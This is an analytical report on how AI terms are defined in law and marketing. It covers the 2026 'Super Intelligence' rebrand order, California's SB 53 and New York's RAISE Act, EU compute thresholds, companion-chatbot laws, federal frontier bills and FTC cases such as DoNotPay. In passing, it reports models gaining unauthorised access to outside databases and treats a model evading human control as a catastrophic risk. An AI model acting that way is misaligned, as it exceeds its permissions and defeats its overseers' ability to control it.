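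The claim about present capabilities is stronger. AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades, and the word "artificial" doesn't convey that. But the order's argument concerns frontier systems, the most capable ones, while the new name applies to less capable systems too.

### A new name with an old definition

The order uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in *15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)*, which Congress passed in January 2021 as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The system must also perceive its environment, automatically turn what it perceives into a model, and use the model to work out options.

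The definition sets no minimum level of performance. A program that suggests films meets it by taking in what a viewer has watched, building a model of the viewer's taste and recommending something else. The program is therefore "Super Intelligence" in a federal report even if its suggestions are poor. A court deciding whether a federal law covers the program would still ask whether it was "artificial intelligence", and would reach the same answer as before the order.

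The order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislation that defines "Super Intelligence" and considers changes to the existing definition of AI. No draft appears to have been public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the term's official meaning. Kratsios only had to send the proposal to the President, so he may have met the deadline without publishing it.

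If the draft definition keeps the current scope, the law would classify a film recommender as super intelligence. A definition limited to the most capable systems would fit the name better, but agencies would then need another name for everything else, since the order tells them to stop using "AI". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), expects proposals to amend the 2021 act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise federal work on AI standards. Congress would have to pass any such change.

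Until then, the burden falls mainly on people who must match documents to one another. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes organisations that will see "SI" in federal material but "AI" in state laws, contracts, supplier questionnaires and their own policies. The two terms have the same scope in some of these documents but not necessarily in all. For example, a company that has agreed by contract to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence" can't assume that a federal form about "SI" covers the same thing, because the contract may have its own definition.

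### California, Congress and mixed usage

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a contrary order on 30 September, one day after Trump's. Giella reports that state agencies will continue to say "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Many leading AI companies are based in California, so the same company's filings will often use both the state and federal terms.

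Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected on different grounds. On 1 December he predicted that Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was referring to a frontier model "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage would tie the name to an ability again. It would also require a test for which models meet that bar, the problem that troubled the drafters of the AGI clause.

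Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. On 20 October, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, the department extended it to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept the old words in legal language and historical records. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) collects examples from the first month:

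- Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities.
- The National Institutes of Health put up a banner warning visitors that they might see both terms.
- The Pentagon announced a project in the old vocabulary one day after the order.
- The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word in a press release.

By December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, but with mixed results. A State Department page described an agreement on AI supply chains as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and six of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

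Some of this is ordinary delay, and some comes from the order's exemptions, since an agency can't rename a project that outside scientists have already named. The same administration had issued an order in June called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which has kept its title. A search for federal AI policy needs both terms, at least for anything published since September.

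### Companies and the public

Several technology executives immediately adopted the name. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, began calling data centres "super intelligence factories", according to *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). When Huang slipped and said "AI" at the White House, he promised to "get good at this". Other executives at the same event kept saying "AI". Some company representatives told Lawler that they would use "SI" with the President and federal agencies, while others did not expect the term to spread much further.

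Their caution was partly political. On 8 October, Trump warned that the White House would regard anyone who refused to use the term as an "ENEMY", though eNCA reports that he did not say what the consequences would be. Later that month he criticised *The Wall Street Journal* for not using it. The order binds only the federal government, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to use the term too. When people choose a word to please or defy a president, listeners learn more about the speaker than about the technology.

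In a YouGov poll in the week of the order, 53% of respondents preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The remaining 38% picked neither or weren't sure. The poll measured which name people liked, days after most of them had first heard the alternative, so it doesn't show whether the new name changes what they believe about AI. Dislike of Trump may also have influenced the answers. In a Quinnipiac poll that eNCA cites, 58% of voters were dissatisfied with his approach to AI and 25% were satisfied.

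The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dube expects the name "Super Intelligence" to frighten people more than "artificial intelligence" does. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis gives a reason to expect divided reactions instead. Investors such as Marc Andreessen associate very powerful AI with scientific breakthroughs and abundance, whereas writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares associate it with human extinction. On Blazakis's account, the new name would excite people who are already hopeful about AI and alarm those who are already worried.

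Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the name by asking two random groups the same questions, one about "AI" and the other about "SI". A survey from before the renaming gives a rough idea of how people feel about what "superintelligence" used to mean. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best of them. For Expert-level AI, 56% thought that nobody should develop it, or only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. For Superhuman AI, 64% thought so, including 30% who said nobody should ever develop it.

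The eight-point gap is in the direction Dube predicts, but it reflects much more than the difference in names. Participants read a long description of each kind of AI, and the one for Superhuman AI mentioned "extreme risks" where the other mentioned "significant risks". If the names and descriptions together moved opinion by only eight points, swapping two words on a website would probably move it less. However, the same people answered both sets of questions, and some may have kept their answers consistent, which would shrink the gap.

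Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues more broadly that grand terms for computer systems distort people's understanding, misdirect their worries and derail policy. Sinha says the panic over rogue machines and the utopian promises rely on the same broken metaphors. Like most criticism of AI vocabulary, the claim about understanding goes beyond what experiments on wording have shown. The renaming did create one clear problem for policy, because Congress already had a bill that used almost the same word.

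### A ban on superintelligence

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) adds that the ban would extend to systems with certain listed "precursor" traits.

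Six days after the bill appeared, Trump's order gave the name of the thing it would outlaw to every AI system in the country.

| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order | "Superintelligence" in the usual sense | Covered by the proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that suggests films | Yes | No | Presumably not |
| The strongest language models of late 2026 | Yes | In some fields, such as parts of mathematics, but not in nearly all | Possibly, if they have the "precursor" traits |
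| A system that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clash would not change what the ban covers, because a statute's own definitions govern its meaning and an executive order about vocabulary can't widen them. The order also doesn't apply to statutory language, so officials could quote the act as Congress wrote it.

A federal agency enforcing the ban would have trouble explaining it, because the agency would have to tell companies that superintelligence is a crime and that Super Intelligence is the administration's priority. The terms would differ only by a space and two capital letters, and they would sound the same in speech. The Federal Trade Commission's press release shows how easily officials lose the distinction even in writing. If Congress then adopted a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" with the present scope, federal law would contain two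 nearly identical terms, one covering most modern software that learns from data and the other covering systems that may not exist yet.

Public debate already faces the same difficulty. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, recently wrote that humanity could hardly keep control of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than people in every field. A reader who has adopted the government's vocabulary could take this as a warning about the chatbots on sale today. They could also take a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban AI, making the proposal sound far more extreme than it is. Opponents of the bill benefit from that misreading, although there is no evidence that the administration intended it.

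*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the renaming as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. That sets it apart from the administration's other new names. "Gulf of America", for example, annoyed many people, but the phrase had no earlier meaning. People who worry about machines that surpass humans now have to say "artificial superintelligence" or explain what they mean.

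*What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. The best systems are getting closer to fitting the label, but the film recommender will not fit it. On 4 December, Trump praised the word again but added, "Sometimes it might be too super."

### The renamed safety institute

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from reducing long-term risks towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

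That renaming was more informative than the later one, because an official who renames an institution can also change what it does. Lutnick criticised earlier regulation and presented the centre as a partner for industry that would develop voluntary standards. The centre lost part of its old agenda along with the word "safety" in its title, so an outsider could have correctly inferred new priorities from the new name. The new name in Trump's order did not change how AI systems work.

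Even so, the centre's name was an imperfect guide to its work. After "safety" was dropped from the name, CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities, including helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

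## How industry terms enter AI legislation

Legislators usually take a name that researchers or companies already use and write their own definition of it. The order on "Super Intelligence" instead changed a name and kept the existing legal definition.

Usually, someone coins a term, officials use it in reports and at summits, and drafters then define it in a bill. That definition, which often includes a compute threshold, determines which companies have duties under the law.

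California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, went through all four. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute written specifically for frontier AI. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces, narrows the scope through five definitions:

- An "artificial intelligence model" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.
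- A "foundation model" is such a model trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.
- A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

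The compute threshold largely determines which developers are covered. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

### "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model"

The term "foundation model" was coined at Stanford in 2021 and was in official use within two years. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, and in June the European Parliament added duties for foundation models to its version of the AI Act. The European Commission's original draft had mostly sorted AI by intended use, which suits a program that screens job applicants but not a model that can do almost anything with text. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), the rapid spread of ChatGPT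 surprised European policymakers and led them to change the Act significantly.

The Parliament's text defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The final Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, regulates the "general-purpose AI model" instead. That name resembles "general purpose AI system", the term in the member states' draft a year earlier. Under the Act's definition, a model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

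The change from "designed for" to "capable of" matters more than the change of name, because a developer's intentions no longer determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. But ability is hard to measure, and the law firm DLA Piper reports that the definition was heavily criticized as vague. The European Commission responded in its 2025 guidelines by saying that it will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

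The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities." A company can use the compute threshold to classify a model quickly and provisionally, but the final classification depends on what the model can do. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the threshold amount, and a model trained with less than that amount is general-purpose if it turns out to be competent at many tasks.

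The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10²². The Commission raised it because its examples of smaller models came from universities and nonprofits doing research, and it did not consider those models typical of what the Act should cover. The Commission says that 10²³ is typical for a model with a billion weights trained on a large amount of data. At roughly six operations per weight for each token, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³. That is slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so many models with a billion weights probably fall below the threshold.

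Chun and colleagues cite reports that the threshold for "systemic risk", 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, was a midpoint between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, the competing demands of the Parliament and the Commission. A negotiated threshold can still work well, but it does not measure where danger begins.

California law now uses the term "foundation model", which the EU dropped. Its three-part definition is almost the same as the one in the European Parliament's 2023 text. California's drafters may have copied that definition or worked from a common source, but the bill does not give its origin.

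### "Frontier AI"

In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed rules for frontier models, which it defined as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Unlike the paper's definition, theirs did not mention danger.

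The British government quickly adopted the word "frontier". In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, on the risks of frontier AI. The government described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, which is close to how the companies used the term. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful frontier models in the same period.

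California's compute threshold for AI models came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the figure in SB 1047, a stricter bill covering models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Exactly one year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces SB 53 back to the vetoed bill.

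New York followed with its own definition of a frontier model in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the term covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them for more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it acquires similar abilities.

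Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced this with California's wording. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new version identifies large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of by their spending on computing. The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier model" nearly word for word and drops the clause on distillation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

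### Whether a definition removes the flattery

Critics say the term "frontier" flatters the companies that use it by associating them with pioneers and presenting their products as the most advanced in existence. They also say it draws regulators' attention towards possible catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions. The philosopher Gina Helfrich argued in 2024 that people who regard AI as an existential risk had promoted the term, and that others should reject it.

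A lawyer could reply that industry labels don't matter in a statute. SB 53 defines "frontier model" by measurable properties, whatever the seller calls the system. A judge deciding whether the law covers a model would look at its training data, design and adaptability, and at the number of operations used to train it. If the drafters had written "Category A model" instead, the same companies would have had the same duties.

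SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations determined which models the law covered when it took effect, but the ordinary meaning of "frontier" matters when the state updates the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Officials will therefore judge the threshold by the everyday idea of a frontier. If most new models passed 10²⁶, a law that called them "Category A" models might continue to cover them all, but SB 53 would give the department a reason to recommend a higher threshold that excluded the weaker ones, whether or not they had become safe.

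The complaint about future risks concerns the duties more than the definition. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades human control. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants would not meet this test. Renaming the law would not change that, so the critics are objecting to the policy, which the word fits.

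Two developments weaken their objection. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, reports that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models exploiting previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. California also addressed present harms when Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after SB 53.

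### What the thresholds leave out

Each of these functional definitions relies on a test that misses systems the definition seems intended to cover.

| Law and legal term | Test | Example of what falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | Usually over 10²³ operations, and generates language, images or video | A model that only predicts the weather, however large |
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A smaller model, unless the Commission designates it |
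| California, and New York as amended: frontier model | Foundation model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | A specialised biology model, however dangerous |
| California, and New York as amended: large frontier developer | Frontier developer with revenue over $500 million | A start-up with billions from investors and few customers |
| New York as first signed: frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million, or a distilled version costing over $5 million | A very large model that was cheap to train |

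The same model can be classified differently under EU and California law. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below California's threshold for a frontier model.

New York's original cost test would have weakened as computing got cheaper. The New York State Senate text of the bill as introduced priced training at the average published rate for cloud computing. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $56 million to reach, so a developer could have trained well past it before meeting the $100 million cost threshold.

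Compute thresholds also do not account for ability that a model gains while answering. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This includes the training that makes a "reasoning model", but the law does not list computation at answer time. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, solved more mathematics problems when it could make 64 attempts at each, although its training compute did not change. A developer just under the threshold can sell a better product by letting the model write for longer or by running it in a loop with tools.

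Adding answer-time computation to the total would not solve this, because one hard question would barely change it. For a model like DeepSeek's R1, 64 attempts at a question, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, while its main training run took about 70 million times as many. If the law instead counted all of a model's use, such a model would pass 10²⁶ operations after writing about 1.4 quadrillion tokens, but that would reflect its popularity rather than its capabilities.

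Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses its output to train a smaller one with 10²⁴. The smaller model is not a frontier model under California law unless officials treat distillation as modifying the larger one, and New York has removed the clause that could have covered some distilled models. According to DLA Piper, the EU also counts the original model's compute, so a distilled version of a general-purpose model is still general-purpose.

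The EU also has difficulty regulating modified models. The Commission generally presumes that a company becomes responsible for a new model if it alters someone else's using more than a third of the original's training compute. The law firm DLA Piper says it has seen institutions materially change an open-weight model's abilities with a small data set and far less compute.

The state laws also apply only to companies that train models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that a company that only licenses, hosts or builds applications on another developer's model is not a frontier developer. A business that connects such a model to customers' bank accounts and sells the result as an agent therefore has no duties under these laws, although the tools and permissions it chooses may determine most of the danger.

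Legislators have reasons to accept these gaps. SB 53 tells the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply. A developer can forecast its training compute from its budget, but it can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Compute works better for choosing who must run such tests than for judging how dangerous a model is. SB 53 uses it that way by requiring large frontier developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the state has no uniform measure of risk as it does for size.

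### "Companion chatbot"

Laws on companion chatbots define them by function, without a compute threshold. Companies such as Replika sold "AI companions" for years before legislators took an interest. Legislators did so largely because of reports of teenagers who had harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, and many video-game characters. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children to take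 breaks. New York's similar law on "AI companions" instead covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship.

Product names are a poor guide to which products companion chatbot laws cover. Zoom sells an "AI Companion" that summarises meetings, and Microsoft introduced Copilot as an "everyday AI companion", but neither description makes a product a companion chatbot in law. ChatGPT doesn't have "companion" in its name, yet it remembers earlier conversations and many people confide in it. A general assistant of this kind may well qualify under California's test, which is based on what a system is capable of. Its maker has a better argument that it doesn't qualify under New York's test, which is based on design.

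This law applies regardless of the model's size. The operator of a role-play app running on a small downloadable model has duties to its users in California, while a developer that used a model trained with 10²⁶ operations only for protein research would have none. That makes sense because the harm comes from the user's relationship with the product. But whether a product meets social needs is more open to dispute than how many operations were used to train its model.

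### The case against regulating "AI"

Some American consumer groups want legislators to go much further in this direction. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America call "AI" a marketing term that is too broad for good rules. They note that people use it for text generators, résumé scanners, facial recognition, licence-plate readers, rent-setting software and spam filters, among other things, and that no "AI bill" in the 2025 legislative session regulated all of these.

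Williams and Winters are mostly concerned with what happens before a vote. When a bill is about "AI", opponents can present a modest rule on one product as an attack on technology that might cure cancer, and legislators come to believe they can't prevent a harm without blocking progress. Williams and Winters recommend that a bill identify a particular technology, setting or harm. Their examples are a ban on making intimate deepfakes without consent, mandatory accuracy tests for automated decision systems, and a ban on chatbots conducting therapy.

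Williams and Winters's advice is good, but it applies more to bill titles and speeches than to operative text. A broad definition of AI does little damage in SB 53, because the duties depend on narrower terms. Replacing "AI" with a plainer term also doesn't guarantee precision. Williams and Winters suggest "automated systems" as the umbrella term, which covers at least as much. They offer no evidence that legislators vote differently when a bill has a more specific name. Researchers could test this with the kind of experiment already run on the public.

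Specific categories also have a drawback, as companion chatbots show. A legislature that writes separate laws for companion chatbots, therapy bots and hiring software has to notice each new product in time, whereas a general law can cover products that don't exist yet.

### How the federal bills define their scope

Congress has so far followed the states in regulating the "frontier". In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to a report on ArcaMax, the draft would require developers with revenue of more than $500 million to publish a safety framework, the same revenue threshold California had used.

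On 23 July, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties would vary with the developer's size, and one sponsor said the bill focused only on "the handful of companies" at the top.

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals then under consideration. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee the testing of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

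| Proposal | Sponsors' description of its scope | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Frontier AI | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | "The most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | "Frontier artificial intelligence" | Government evaluators inside companies, and standards that models must meet |

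Jacobs's and Schiff's announcements describe advanced AI without defining it, so a voter could not tell from either one whether a particular company would be covered. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, switches between "frontier labs", "frontier models" and "the most powerful AI systems" and gives no numerical threshold. Schiff's announcement, as Targeted News Service reproduces it, uses "most advanced" and "most dangerous" as if they meant the same thing. Compute thresholds rely on the same assumption.

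The SAFE AI Act would also regulate some things that training compute doesn't measure. It would let CAISI, the renamed safety institute, require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. This liability wouldn't depend on whether the seller called the product an agent. Limiting the growth of capabilities would require an agreed way to measure them, a problem that compute thresholds let legislators avoid. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

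The term "frontier" could also determine which state laws remain in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not child-safety laws. Under such a rule, a state could keep a law on chatbots that talk to children but lose one on models that help build weapons, so lawyers would argue over which category a law belonged to. The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

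### Documented influence and inference

Industry has tried to write some of this law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed that it was proposing a law, and *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (New Vision, 2026) quotes a spokesperson describing duties for "frontier developers", including tests of the most powerful models and independent evaluation.

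Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws that govern "frontier AI". Hashim reports that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that this language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim infers that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. The draft shows what wording Anthropic wanted, but the company's motive is harder to establish. The draft has not become law.

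SB 53 also borrowed a practice from industry. In the bill, the Legislature found that major developers had already voluntarily adopted "frontier AI frameworks" as "an industry best practice", and it made such frameworks compulsory for the largest of them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments replaced the bill's earlier name for these documents, "safety and security protocols", and narrowed several definitions. Neither the bill nor the analysis shows that a company asked for the new name or the narrower definitions.

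Other records credit groups outside the companies with shaping SB 53. A bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode, and Secure AI Project. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, credits the main additions to an expert group that Newsom had convened. Advocates of strict rules on advanced AI have used "frontier" as readily as the companies have.

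Chun and colleagues describe lobbying over the EU's AI Act by large technology companies and by President Macron, who wanted exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. That lobbying concerned the Act's duties and doesn't show that anyone pressed for "general-purpose" in place of "foundation". The member states' earlier use of similar wording is a simpler explanation for the choice of term.

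The evidence that industry influenced the British government's use of "frontier" is mostly timing. Company employees helped write the 2023 paper, four companies put the word in the name of their forum, and the government renamed its taskforce within weeks. Officials very probably took the word from that discussion, but the order of events can't show whether they chose it to please the companies or because everyone they consulted already used it.

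People also move between research, companies and government. *Trust but Verify* discloses that two of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, so this is not evidence that either company shaped its advice. Such moves do help explain how companies, researchers and officials come to share a vocabulary without anyone lobbying for it.

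## How advertising and securities law treat misleading AI labels

A company that merely sells a scripted chatbot as an "agent" is subject to older laws against deceiving customers and investors, but not to the state laws on frontier AI. The older laws don't list approved terms, so regulators determine what people would understand the seller's words to mean and check whether that was true.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals mainly with claims to customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with claims to investors. Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for fraud.

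### The legal test

The FTC still applies the test for deception in its 1983 policy statement (FTC, 1983). For an AI product, the test reduces to four questions.

1. What would a reasonable buyer take the claim to mean? The FTC judges the "net impression" that the whole advertisement makes on its intended audience. It ignores outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.
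2. Could the claim be true or false? The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, meaning exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously.
3. Did the seller have evidence? An objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a claim with nothing behind it is deceptive even if nobody has proved it false.
4. Did the claim matter? It must be likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes this for anything a seller states outright and for a product's central characteristics.

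The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who believed the claim, or prove that the seller meant to deceive. Small print often fails to correct a false headline, and a seller who misleads a buyer at first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Tesla's defence in California, that buyers saw accurate warnings, would therefore be risky in an FTC case.

Securities law uses a similar test, based on a reasonable investor instead of a reasonable buyer. To prove fraud, the SEC or a prosecutor usually also has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The rules for investment advisers also cover careless statements.

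### Why a bare name is hard to challenge

A seller can be liable for a vague claim. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one, even if most buyers understood the claim the other way. *AI Washing* (Collins, 2026) compares "AI" with "natural", which companies used for years without an agreed definition. Customers sued over "natural" anyway, and the dispute became about what the word led them to expect.

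When a seller only implies a claim, the FTC may need surveys or testimony from experts or customers to prove what buyers understood. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its staff had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A case over the word "agent" alone could fail for the same reason, since no published experiment seems to have isolated what buyers infer from it. A case over "Autopilot" would be easier to prove because the insurance institute's survey measured what drivers infer from that name.

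A specific promise removes most of this difficulty. Suppose a vendor offers an online shop a support bot that can only display prepared answers.

| Vendor's claim | What the shop's owner would probably expect | Can anyone check it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The future of customer service" | Nothing definite | No | Puffery |
| "An AI agent" | Software that deals with requests by itself, though owners may differ | Only after settling what "agent" means | Hard to prove without a survey |
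| "An AI agent that pays refunds without your staff" | Customers get refunds and employees do nothing | Yes, by testing it | Deceptive, since the bot can't pay anyone |
| "Does the work of a full-time employee" | It performs about as well as a person | Yes, by comparing the two | Deceptive unless the vendor has evidence |

A grand label can also make a false claim more persuasive. In a 1978 decision, the FTC considered a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". The seller called the phrase puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and would make buyers more likely to believe them.

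### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, a subscription service that produced legal documents, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". That phrase alone might have passed as a joke, but DoNotPay also told customers that they could "sue anyone at the press of a button" and produce "Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time", as Commissioner Ferguson (2024) noted in his concurring statement. Commissioner Holyoak (2024), in her own concurring statement, cited the company's claim that the service could find legal violations on a business's website from only an email address.

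The FTC announced its complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of cases over deceptive uses of AI. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had retained no lawyers to check the quality of its work. Because the case rested largely on this missing evidence, the FTC did not have to decide what a robot lawyer is.

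DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also forbids the company to claim, without adequate evidence, that the service can do what a human lawyer does. The company could therefore make the claim again if it improved the product and tested it properly.

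### Software to replace a sales team

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold coaching and software to small businesses. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggested this might be the first consumer-protection case over the marketing of agentic AI or claims about replacing employees.

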